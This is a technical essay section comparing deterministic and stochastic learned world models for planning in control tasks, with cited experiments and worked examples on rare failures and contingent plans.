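The arguments about branches and values matter less if deterministic models already plan well enough on the tasks that engineers run. Several groups have tested this by running the same planner with a deterministic model and a stochastic one, which returns a spread of next states, and comparing the scores. The deterministic models usually did about as well, and sometimes better. But most of the test tasks allow only one outcome for each state and action, so the scores are limited evidence about rare crashes.

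### Five simulated bodies

In *Learning Dynamics Models for Model Predictive Agents*, Lutter, Hasenclever and colleagues (2021) used five simulated tasks from the DeepMind Control Suite. The planner had to swing up a pole on a cart, spin an object with a mechanical finger, catch a ball in a cup, make a two-legged walker walk and make a humanoid stand. For each task, they recorded 500 episodes from an agent at five stages of its training, so the data ranged from random movements to skilled ones. They trained ensembles of five networks, each of which predicted either a single next state or a Gaussian over next states.

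On four tasks, planning with either kind of ensemble earned nearly as much reward as planning with the simulator. Both kinds failed on the humanoid, where the planner found actions that the models predicted would let the humanoid float in mid-air.

The deterministic networks planned as well as the stochastic ensembles only when trained with a multi-step loss. With this loss, a network predicts several steps ahead from its own predictions, and training reduces the squared error over all the steps. When the deterministic networks were trained by squared error on single steps, the stochastic ensembles planned better, as in the PETS experiments. Training on three to five steps worked best. Longer sequences reduced the prediction error further, but the planner's reward fell on the finger and ball tasks.

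Lutter and colleagues didn't train the stochastic networks this way, because the likelihood of a state several steps ahead has no exact formula. Those networks needed noise added to their inputs instead, at least for the walker and the ball. The two kinds of network differed in training method too, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of predicting a spread.

In *A Multi-step Loss Function for Robust Learning of the Dynamics*, Benechehab, Thomas and colleagues (2024) found that models trained on single steps were strong baselines when the dynamics were deterministic, and that a multi-step loss helped more when the recorded states contained measurement noise. They suggest that Lutter and colleagues saw gains only over short sequences because their loss weighted every step equally.

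The deterministic ensembles had a clear advantage when Lutter and colleagues trained a model on one of the walker's tasks and used it for another. The table gives average rewards, with 1,000 as the maximum:

| Trained on | Used for | Deterministic | Stochastic | Simulator itself |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standing | Walking | 854 | 426 | 921 |
| Standing | Running | 395 | 141 | 590 |
| Walking | Running | 504 | 301 | 590 |
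| Running | Standing | 865 | 669 | 968 |

When the planner replanned less often, the deterministic models also kept their scores on the walker and the ball, while the stochastic models' scores fell sharply.

Prediction error was a poor guide to planning performance. On the ball task, the planner did well only with a coarse time step of about 1/25 of a second, even though the prediction error was about ten times that of a step half as long. Prediction error is also a poor guide when falls are rare, because a rare fall barely affects the training loss.

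### Walking robots

Byravan, Hasenclever and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Model-Based Planning and Planner Amortization for Continuous Control*, compared the two kinds of model on bodies that are harder to control: a simulated ant with 8 joints and the OP3, a small humanoid robot with 20. Each had to walk forwards, walk backwards and move through a series of target poses drawn from thousands. The deterministic model was a single network trained by squared error over sequences of ten steps. The stochastic models followed PETS, with three Gaussian networks on most tasks and one for the ant's poses.

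Deterministic and stochastic models performed about equally well on most tasks. The stochastic models did slightly better on the OP3's target poses, but the gap shrank when the robot acted without the planner, using only its learned policy. Ensembles of one, three and five networks did about equally well. The averages cover four training runs for the poses and only two for walking, so small differences could easily have gone unnoticed.

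Another experiment in the paper suggests that the choice of model mattered so little because the search limited performance, so a better model could have added almost nothing. When the planner searched among purely random actions, the OP3 scored only about 13 points for walking forwards even with the exact simulator, while a well-trained agent scores about 480. When the planner started from actions that a pretrained policy proposed, it scored 170 on the target poses with the learned deterministic model and 178 with the simulator, while a well-trained agent scores about 730.

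### Acrobot and the jump at 180 degrees

The most informative comparison uses a much simpler machine, Acrobot, which is a double pendulum with a motor only at the joint between its two links. The reward is the height of the tip, from 0 when both links hang down to 4 when both stand upright. Kégl, Hurtado and Thomas (2021), in *Model-Based Micro-Data Reinforcement Learning*, trained many models on this system and used the same simple planner with each. The planner tries 100 random sequences of ten actions in the model, carries out the first action of the best one and plans again.

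They ran everything twice, once with the model predicting the sine and cosine of each angle and once with it predicting the angle itself. The scores below are scaled so that random actions score 0 and the same planner with the real dynamics scores 100.

| Model | Sine and cosine | Raw angles |
|---|---|---|
| Mixture of ten Gaussians, sampled | 97.7 | 96.3 |
| The same kind of mixture, mean only | 98.6 | 70.9 |
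| Single Gaussian, sampled | 98.2 | 73.0 |
| PETS | 99.2 | 71.5 |
| Deterministic network trained by squared error | 96.3 | 70.3 |

When angles were represented as sines and cosines, predicting only the mean did not hurt performance. A version of PETS that propagated each network's mean instead of drawing samples got the top score, 99.5. The mean-only versions consistently scored slightly higher than the sampled ones, though the difference was not significant. With raw angles, only the sampled mixtures came close to the planner with the real dynamics. They also learned faster, reaching 70 per cent of the possible improvement after about 1,700 steps of data, compared with about 4,000 when the planner used the mixture's mean.

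Acrobot's physics is smooth and deterministic, and the branches come from how the angle is recorded. The upper link's angle is 0 degrees when the link hangs down and 180 when it stands upright, and just past the top the recorded value jumps to −180. Suppose the link is near the top and about to reach either 179 degrees or 181, which is recorded as −179. A model trained on limited data can't predict the link's position to within a degree or two, so it can't tell which of these two recorded values, 358 degrees apart, will come next.

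If the two are equally likely, the prediction that minimises squared error is their average, 0 degrees. At that angle the link hangs straight down, which is the worst pose instead of the best. Encoded as sine and cosine, the two poses are (0.017, −0.9998) and (−0.017, −0.9998), and their average is (0, −0.9998), which is an upright link to within rounding.

More data would narrow the region of uncertainty, but a network that computes a continuous function can't jump from 180 to −180 degrees. As its input crosses the top, its output has to pass through every angle in between. The error is confined to a narrow band of states, but the reward leads the planner towards those states.

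The upright position is also unstable, so a tiny difference decides which way the machine falls. Kégl and colleagues examined one such moment, with Acrobot nearly motionless at the top, and simulated the next ten steps with each model. On raw angles, the network trained by squared error predicted a fall to the wrong side, so its whole trajectory was wrong. The mixture's mean landed between the two sides, at an angle to which the mixture gave almost no probability. The single Gaussian's prediction reflected the uncertainty, but its samples were scattered over the gap between the sides and beyond them. Only the sampled mixture gave the actual outcome a high probability. PETS doesn't solve this problem because each of its networks is trained on examples from both sides and outputs one Gaussian to cover them all.

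Comparing a sampled mixture with its own mean resembles Huang's navigation experiment, but here each planner also collected its own training data, so the 25-point gap includes the effect of different data. The result also supports the case for deterministic models, because a change of coordinates raised the squared-error network from 70 to 96 without any branches. An engineer who knows about the jump can remove it because 179 and −179 degrees are nearly the same pose. The same fix would not work for a drone that might keep flying or crash, because a state description that placed those two outcomes close together would hide the crash.

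With sines and cosines, the squared-error network also scored slightly but significantly lower (96.3) than the best network of the same family that was trained by Gaussian likelihood and used only for its mean prediction (98.7). Kégl and colleagues suspect that learning a variance for each input steadies training and makes errors build up less over several steps. Their results therefore support deterministic prediction more than they support training by squared error. They also leave open whether the findings hold beyond Acrobot.

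### A racing car on a hidden track

CarRacing is a driving game in which the model can't see the track beyond the current frame, so the same frame and steering can lead to different views. Lindenberg and Chitta (2026) used it in *Valdi* to test a diffusion model inside a planner similar to TD-MPC. Their model predicts five latent states at once, covering 15 frames. For the baseline, they replaced it with a deterministic network of about the same size and left everything else unchanged. They trained each system twice and tested it on 100 fixed tracks.

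With one denoising step, the diffusion model drove as well as the deterministic network. This is weaker evidence for deterministic models than it appears, because both systems gave the planner roughly one future. With one step, a diffusion model returns something close to an average, as in the game Boxing, and Lindenberg and Chitta observed that this model's predictions varied little and typically showed a single continuation of the track.

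The runs with more denoising steps are a better test. The predicted futures became much more varied, with the road bending in different directions, and the driving became slightly worse. Lindenberg and Chitta give two reasons for the worse driving. The networks that estimate reward and value were trained on states produced in one denoising step, so states produced in several steps were outside their training data. The planner was also badly suited to using varied futures. It compares 512 action sequences at a time, and it may choose one only because its randomly drawn track happened to be easy.

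The drop in performance was within the variation between the two training runs, so it may not be real. A hidden bend may also matter little if it comes into view in time for the car to steer. The experiment supports, at most, the claim that extra variety didn't help this planner in this game.

Lindenberg and Chitta also compared the value of each imagined state with the value of the state that the car later reached. One step ahead, the diffusion model overestimated the value by 1.53 and the deterministic network by 0.62. Five steps ahead, where the planner relies on the value most, the overestimates were 3.52 and 3.65, a difference that is also within the variation between runs.

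### What a task without randomness can show

Researchers who favour separate branches reply that the result of these comparisons was inevitable. If a simulator is deterministic and the model receives the complete state, only one next state is possible, so squared error has no different outcomes to average. Lutter and colleagues themselves note that most experiments with stochastic models use deterministic environments. Like Voelcker and colleagues, they suggest that stochastic models help there because the added spread makes the model's mistakes harder to exploit. Barsainyan and colleagues describe most widely used benchmarks as deterministic or nearly so.

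This view is strongest for the walking robots and the pole on a cart. In Acrobot, limited data can create branches even though the system is deterministic, and contacts between objects may do something similar. Both kinds of model solved the ball task, but the planner sometimes found actions that made the predicted ball pass through the cup, even though the models handled such collisions correctly on recorded actions. A ball that just clears the rim and one that just hits it start from almost the same state, and a network that smooths over neighbouring inputs will blur the difference.

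A simulator can also be deterministic but unpredictable from the model's inputs. *Model-Based Reinforcement Learning for Atari* (2019) points out that the Atari games follow fixed rules but look random to a model that receives only the last four frames. In Kung Fu Master, the screen always looks the same after the player defeats a group of opponents, so the model can't tell from the frames which opponents will appear next. The paper's stochastic model sampled possible opponents and rendered them sharply.

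The usual practice of scoring planners by average reward can also hide rare failures. Suppose that one episode in a thousand ended in a crash and earned nothing, while every other episode earned 1,000. The average would be 999, a drop far smaller than the difference between two training runs. A test of 100 episodes would include no crash about nine times out of ten, so a planner that ignored the hazard would look as good as one that avoided it. The average also counts a crash as just one lost episode, although a drone that falls on a street can do far more harm than a missed delivery.

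### Benchmarks with random transitions

A few recent experiments deliberately add randomness to the task. *Neural ODE and SDE Models for Adaptation and Planning* (Han, Ioannou and colleagues, 2026) first compares two models of a pole balanced on a cart, where a random force pushes the cart at every step. One model learned the average motion by squared error. The other added a learned random term and was trained against a second network, which was trained to distinguish the model's trajectories from real ones. Han and colleagues trained a control policy entirely inside each model and tested it on the real task. The policy from the random model performed nearly as well as one trained on the real task, while the policy from the averaged model did much worse. The pushes cancel out in the averaged model, so a policy trained there probably never learns to recover from one.

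The advantage generally held for a swimmer whose joint stiffness varied at random and for a hopper and a walker in random wind, over five runs each. The two models differ in training method as well as randomness, so the comparison isn't perfectly controlled. The noise was Gaussian, with a single peak, so averaging can do harm even when the outcomes don't fall into separate branches.

In one experiment in the same paper, modeling the average motion was enough to improve a policy. Han and colleagues lengthened the pole and adapted a policy that had already learned to cope with random pushes. Their method predicts the state the old policy would have reached with the old pole, then chooses an action that brings the new pole to that state on average. Three models of the average motion, one trained by squared error, gave similar results over four runs, and all beat the unadapted policy. None of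 the adapted policies planned with the full spread of possible outcomes, so the experiment can't show whether that would have been better.

Adding noise to a task doesn't always make it a useful test of deterministic models. *Benchmarking Reinforcement Learning via Stochastic Converse Optimality* (2026) generates control problems whose best policy and value function are known in advance, so a researcher could measure exactly how far a planner falls short. The noise is Gaussian with a fixed spread, and in the paper's main specialisation the value function is quadratic. Under those conditions, as with certainty equivalence, a planner whose model predicts the average next state correctly makes no mistakes. The paper lists heavy-tailed disturbances, in which extreme events are more common than under a Gaussian, among the things its noise leaves out.

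*One Life to Learn* (2025) uses Crafter-OO, an environment with random dynamics, to test whether a model can tell effective strategies from ineffective ones. The deterministic model in the comparison, WorldCoder, is a program written by a language model, so the benchmark tests the assumption of determinism but not the averaging caused by squared error.

The closest thing to a rare branch is in the Atari benchmark of Barsainyan and colleagues. In their version of BankHeist, a maze game, the robber jumps to another city with probability 0.001 at each step. They repeated one action for 1,000 steps and compared the variance of the real states with the variance predicted by two world models, DreamerV3 and STORM. The jumps raised the real variance by about 300 and the predicted variance by about 0.01 or less. Both models are stochastic by design, so being able to represent several outcomes wasn't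 enough for them to capture this one. However, a run of 1,000 steps contains about one jump on average, so the real variance figure rests on very few events.

High scores on such a benchmark don't prove that an agent handles chance well either. In BankHeist, DreamerV3 learned to stay near the city gates and rob nearby banks, which kept it away from most of the added randomness, while STORM explored the cities and was exposed to all of it. Barsainyan and colleagues didn't test a deterministic model trained by squared error, though their benchmark includes the rare event that the other comparisons lack.

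## What happens to the average over several steps

A planner that looks one step ahead uses an averaged state once, to compute a cost. A planner that looks ten steps ahead also feeds that state back into the model as though it were real and chooses later actions to suit it. The four views differ most on how much harm this does.

### Feeding an average back into the model

Suppose a drone has a 2 per cent risk of falling at each time step and stays on the ground once it has fallen. If a flying drone is slightly too high or too low, its autopilot returns it to 30 metres within one step. For the first step the model predicts 29.4 metres, as before, and the planner feeds this height back in. The training data contain plenty of drones at 29.4 metres, and 98 per cent of them were at 30 metres one step later. The model therefore predicts 29.4 metres again, and at every later step.

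In reality, 0.98¹⁰, or 82 per cent, of the drones are still flying after ten steps, and the average height, counting the wrecks, is 24.5 metres. After 100 steps only 13 per cent are flying and the average is 4 metres, while the rollout is still at 29.4. The one-step model makes no mistake about any real state. The rollout goes wrong because, in general,

E[ f(s₁) ] ≠ f( E[s₁] ).

The left side applies the model f to each possible state after the first step and averages the results, giving 0.98 × 29.4 + 0.02 × 0 = 28.8 metres. The right side applies f once, to the average state, and gives 29.4 metres. The two sides agree if f is linear, which is one of the conditions for certainty equivalence. Here f is discontinuous, because a crashed drone stays where it is and a flying drone climbs back.

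The same problem occurs in statistical forecasting. According to *Bootstrap Prediction Inference of Non-linear Autoregressive Models* (2023), when the next value in a series is a nonlinear function of earlier ones, repeating the best one-step prediction doesn't give the best prediction several steps ahead, even if the forecaster knows the exact parameters. The review *Forecasting* (2020) calls such repeated forecasts asymptotically biased, which means that more data don't remove the error. The 2023 paper instead simulates many futures and averages only at the end, much as PETS does with its particles.

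The drone's averaged height at least lies where the model has data, but this isn't true for a self-driving taxi that follows a car towards a lorry parked in the middle of a wide road. The lorry extends 1.25 metres to each side of its centre. Cars pass 2.5 metres to the left or right of that centre equally often, so their average position is the lorry's centre. No recorded car was there, so training didn't constrain the model's output for that input. The model may next predict that the car comes out at the far end of the lorry. If the records include a few collisions, it may instead predict that the car stands still, and the taxi then brakes for an accident that isn't going to happen. Either way, the rest of the rollout starts from an invented state.

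The penalty for leaving the training data, mentioned earlier, could catch this case but not the drone's, since 29.4 metres is an ordinary height.

### Predicting several steps at once

A designer can avoid the feedback by training a model to predict the state h steps ahead directly, from the present state and the whole sequence of actions:

s(t+h) = f( s(t), a(t), …, a(t+h−1) ).

With squared error, the best prediction at a given horizon is the conditional mean. For the drone, the correct mean after ten steps is 24.5 metres, but the planner can't use it to find the risk. By then 18 per cent of the drones have crashed, so with a penalty of 1,000 per crash the expected penalty is 183. The planner computes a crash penalty of zero because 24.5 metres is far above the 1-metre boundary.

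*Bootstrap Prediction Inference of Non-linear Autoregressive Models* notes that repeating the one-step prediction fails under absolute error, even if the model is linear. The drone's median height after one step is 30 metres, so repeating that prediction gives 30 metres forever. A model trained by absolute error to predict each step directly would predict the ground from step 35 onwards, because more than half of the drones have fallen by then.

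*Learning Accurate Long-term Dynamics for Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (Lambert, Wilcox and colleagues, 2020) uses direct prediction for another reason, to avoid the small errors that multiply each time a model receives its own output. Because a sequence of actions makes a long input, the model instead takes the parameters of the controller that produces the actions and the number of steps to look ahead. Each recorded run of 100 steps then yields about 5,000 training pairs, because any state can serve as the start and any later one as the target. On a simulated pole on a cart, a five-jointed arm and a small quadrotor, the direct models were clearly more accurate than one-step models beyond about 50 steps. None of these systems had outcomes that could branch in two distinct ways, so the gain comes from avoiding accumulated error, not from handling branches better.

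Whether direct prediction is more accurate depends on the amount of data and the form of the model. *Fast Inference-Time Policy Refinement via Action-Affine World Models* (2026) proves that, for models whose predictions change linearly with small corrections to the planned actions, dropping the requirement that each step build on the one before can't raise the lowest achievable squared error. A model trained on limited data may not get near that minimum. *Statistical Efficiency of Single- and Multi-step Models for Forecasting and Control* (2026) reports an experiment with 200 simulated datasets of 300 observations each from a nonlinear system. When the one-step model had the right form, repeating it gave the lowest error several steps ahead. The same model trained with a multi-step loss came second, and direct prediction came last.

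According to *Forecasting*, direct prediction is more robust when the model's form is wrong, at least for linear models. For nonlinear models, *Epistemic Error Decomposition for Multi-step Time Series Forecasting* (2025) gives an example in which a one-step formula with three coefficients, applied twice, becomes a two-step formula with five. The three original coefficients determine all five, which restricts the repeated formula, but it can also contain interactions that a direct formula lacks. Which formula fits better depends on the process that produced the data.

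Replacing the average with separate probabilities at each horizon can produce trajectories that switch between possible outcomes. Huang made simulated videos in which an object turns down, goes straight on or turns up. A model with a separate three-part mixture for every future frame reproduced all three possibilities at each frame. But because it drew the direction afresh for each frame, 99.6 per cent of its sampled trajectories changed direction at least once. A planner using these samples would have evaluated zigzags that no object follows. When the model drew one direction for the whole trajectory, the switching disappeared.

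In the navigation task with the disc, Huang also trained a mixture model to make its direct predictions agree with its rollouts. The extra loss reduced the disagreement by 22 per cent, but the average error in the branch probabilities rose from 1.6 to 5.4 percentage points. Agreement between the two kinds of prediction therefore does not guarantee that either is right.

### Choosing before and after looking

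Suppose a robot has to reach a room. It can take a safe route at a cost of 6, or walk to a junction at a cost of 1 and see there which of two doors is open. Each door is equally likely to be the open one. Going through the open door costs 1, and getting past the closed one costs 10.

A robot that looks first and then chooses a door has a total cost of 1 + 1 = 2. A planner that has to fix the whole sequence of actions in advance computes an expected cost of 1 + (1 + 10)/2 = 6.5 for either door, so it takes the safe route, which costs 6. Averaging the doors still gives the correct expected cost for any fixed sequence here. If the state has a flag that is 1 when the left door is open, the cost of going left is 10 − 9 × flag, which is linear, so the averaged flag of 0.5 gives the correct 5.5. The planner's cost is 4 higher than the robot's because, with a single predicted future, it can't plan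 to choose a door based on what it sees.

More samples don't help if the plan is still a fixed sequence of actions. PETS draws 20 particles, and the left door would be open in about ten of them and the right door in the others. All 20 would still carry out the same actions, so the average cost would again be about 6.5. Chua and colleagues mention optimising a rule that maps states to actions, but they chose sequences, partly because these are simpler to implement and take less computation.

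Replanning recovers the loss only if the robot gets as far as the junction. If the left door is open with probability p, the plan "go left" has a computed cost of 1 + p + 10(1 − p) = 11 − 9p, which falls below 6 once p exceeds 5/9. At p = 0.6 the computed cost is 5.6, so the robot sets off, replans at the junction and goes through whichever door is open, for a total cost of 2. At p = 0.5 it never sets off. A model that returned only the most likely outcome would do better here than one that returned the average, since it would predict an open door and a cost of 2, and the robot would see at the junction which door was open. If the junction revealed nothing, the computed cost would still be 2, but the robot's actual cost would average 6.5 at even odds.

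The planner can also end its rollout at the junction and use a value function to estimate the remaining cost. A robot that can see which door is open has a remaining cost of 1 in either case, so a value function learned from real experience gives −1 for both. The average of the two values is also −1, and the total cost is correctly 2. Kudashkina and colleagues recommend this update for linear values. An averaged state can therefore be harmless at the end of a rollout but harmful in the middle, where the actions that follow it are fixed for both doors.

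The 1996 paper *Planning for Contingencies* made the point about lost options long before learned models became common. It argues that planners that assume a predictable world may give up options they would have kept had they anticipated problems. Its example of a contingent plan is to take one avenue and use another if the first is blocked.

The two-door problem also arises in driving. In *Contingencies from Observations* (Rhinehart, He and colleagues, 2021), a simulated car has to turn left across the path of an oncoming car that may or may not yield. The best plan is to enter the intersection, see what the other driver does, and then turn or wait. The experiment also included overtaking and a right turn, with 30 test drives for each scenario. In the table, the first number is how many drives reached the goal, and the second is how many did so as quickly as an expert and without a near-collision.

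| Planner | Left turn | Overtaking | Right turn |
|---|---|---|---|
| One fixed path for the car | 30, 0 | 30, 0 | 30, 0 |
| Treats the other driver's choices as its own to make | 30, 9 | 29, 12 | 23, 9 |
| Plan that depends on the other driver | 29, 28 | 27, 27 | 27, 27 |

The planner with a fixed path always waited until the other car had gone. Rhinehart and colleagues gave it the actual set of paths from which they had generated the training data, so its delays don't come from a badly learned model. The second planner assumed that the other driver would cooperate, and had a near-collision whenever the driver didn't. The comparison favours contingent plans because the scenarios were designed to require them. Even so, the contingent planner failed to reach the goal in 7 of 90 drives, while the planner that waited always reached it.

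*RACP* (2024) reports a similar result in simulated overtaking. A planner that optimised a single plan against all the predicted behaviours of the other vehicle failed to overtake, while one with a separate continuation for each behaviour succeeded.

### Credit for luck

The robot at the two doors undervalues a route on which it could react. A deterministic model trained on rewards and values can make the opposite error if it learns from an agent that did react. The earlier two-bear example shows how. *Causally Correct Partial Models for Reinforcement Learning* calls this problem AvoidFuzzyBear and uses the same payoffs, except that hugging the real bear earns −0.5 instead of −1. Staying at home still earns 0.6, and an agent that can tell the bears apart earns 0.5 in the forest.

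The fixed plan "go, then hug" is really worth 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × (−0.5) = 0.25. But a model that predicts reward from the start and the actions learns the average over the recorded hugs. If a share q of those hugs involved teddies, the predicted reward is

q × 1 + (1 − q) × (−0.5) = 1.5q − 0.5.

The prediction exceeds 0.6 when q is above 73 per cent. If the agent had hugged at random, q would be 50 per cent and the model would be right about the fixed plan. If the agent makes the correct choice nine times out of ten, q is 90 per cent and the model predicts 0.85, because it attributes to hugging a good outcome that depended on having met a teddy.

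In the paper's test of this case, the recorded agent went to the forest half the time and chose correctly there with probability 0.9. A policy trained inside the deterministic model earned less than 0.6, although the model predicted it would earn more. In another test, with 500 randomly generated policies, the model's estimates became less realistic as the policy that supplied the data improved. The error therefore grows as training succeeds, unlike error caused by a shortage of data.

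Voelcker and colleagues' proof that a deterministic model can match the expected value covers only one step, so the bear example doesn't contradict it. After "go" alone, the model correctly predicts 0.5, because the agent took that action before any bear appeared. The prediction fails at the second action because that action depended on the bear.

The same fact partly explains why MuZero, whose model is deterministic, often avoids the trap. Its tree search values a move by averaging the estimates collected below it. The first estimate for the forest is the correct 0.5, which is less than 0.6, so the search is unlikely to explore the forest further. If it does, and tries hugging once and running once, the average is still (0.5 + 1 + 0)/3 = 0.5. The misleading estimate dominates the average only after many more simulations. The two reasons given earlier, the preference for familiar actions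 and the shallower search with chance nodes, also keep the search close to the first, correct estimate.

These protections weaken as the search gets deeper. When the search tried every branch, the deterministic model misled the agent once the search reached a depth of three, the minimum needed to include the second action. In MiniPacman, a small maze game with randomly moving ghosts, the agent also earned visibly less with the deterministic model than with the corrected one when both models learned from the same recorded play.

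The paper's correction also gives the model the action the agent intended before any random exploration changed it. The model learns how likely each intention is. In the forest, it predicts that the agent will intend to hug half the time, which in effect means it has met a teddy, so the estimated value of going into the forest is 0.5. The search only has to branch over a few intentions, not every image the agent might receive. The correction requires some random exploration in the data, so that the agent sometimes hugs without intending to.

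Direct prediction over several steps shares this weakness with the collision predictors discussed earlier. The models of Lambert and colleagues should be less affected, because they take the controller as input instead of its actions. Their predictions therefore include the controller's reactions.

### What replanning can correct

Supporters of deterministic models answer much of this by pointing out that a planner doesn't carry out its whole plan before predicting again. In the taxi example, the car ahead has moved half a metre to the left one second after the first prediction. Nearly all recorded cars that had moved that far left went on to pass on the left, so the new prediction, still an average, is 2.5 metres to the left, which is a real route. Because of the first prediction's error, the taxi braked unnecessarily for one second.

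The best record of this strategy comes from planning competitions. FF-Replan, which won the 2004 International Probabilistic Planning Competition, kept only the most likely outcome of each action and made a plan with a fast deterministic planner. Whenever something unexpected happened, it planned again. It reached the goal in all 30 trials on every problem in which trucks sometimes drove to the wrong city (Yoon, Fern and Givan, 2007, *FF-Replan*), because a truck in the wrong city can drive on.

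Two of the competition's problems differ mainly in whether a flat tyre can end the trip. In both, a driver chooses between two routes, one of which has spare tyres along the way, and each drive carries a small chance of a flat. In one version the driver can pay to call for help, and FF-Replan succeeded in 30 of 30 trials. In the other, a flat tyre without a spare ends the trip, and FF-Replan succeeded in 7 of 30, while another entrant succeeded in all 30. FF-Replan planned with a deterministic version of the problem that left out flat tyres, so nothing favoured the route with spares. It used the most likely outcome rather than an average, but an averaged state in which the tyre is 2 per cent flat would give most planners no more warning.

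Keeping the probabilities wasn't enough to solve every such problem. In a game with blocks that may explode, FF-Replan succeeded in 3 of 30 trials and the other entrants in none. Yoon and colleagues later repeatedly simulated each possible first action with the true probabilities, letting FF-Replan choose the actions after that. This significantly improved its results on a later version of the game, so a little sampling when choosing an action can considerably improve a deterministic planner.

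treszkai (2018), in *Probabilistically interesting planning problems*, summarises the conditions under which Iain Little and Sylvie Thiébaux found that such planners lose. There must be more than one way to the goal, a choice that changes the odds between them, and a dead end that the planner could have made less likely without giving up on the goal. Their example is a person stuck on a roof whose ladder has fallen. Calling for help always works. Climbing down alone is shorter but ends in a fatal fall 40 per cent of the time. A planner that keeps the likeliest outcome assumes a safe climb, and replanning can't help the person who falls.

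One deterministic version of this problem does give the right answer, by listing every outcome as a separate action with a penalty of −log(probability). The climb then has a penalty of −log 0.6 = 0.51, and calling for help has a penalty of 0. treszkai adds that the same method gives worse plans than a probabilistic planner on many other problems.

For a drone, the risk of a crash may be spread over many steps. Suppose a route has 100 steps, each with a 0.1 per cent chance of a fatal fall, and a crash costs 1,000. The total risk is 9.5 per cent and the expected crash cost is 95, so a detour that costs 20 more is worth taking. A planner with an averaged state computes a crash cost of zero at the start. It replans at every step from a drone that is still flying at 30 metres, and computes zero each time. Frequent replanning repeats the error because the first observation that contradicts the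 prediction is the fall itself.

The outcome could be different if the fault gave a sign early enough. Suppose a failing motor vibrates for three seconds before it stops, and an emergency landing takes two. If the state includes the vibration, a crash becomes the most likely prediction once the vibration starts, and the planner can replan and land in time. If the motor vibrated for only one second, the prediction could be just as correct, but there would be too little time to land.
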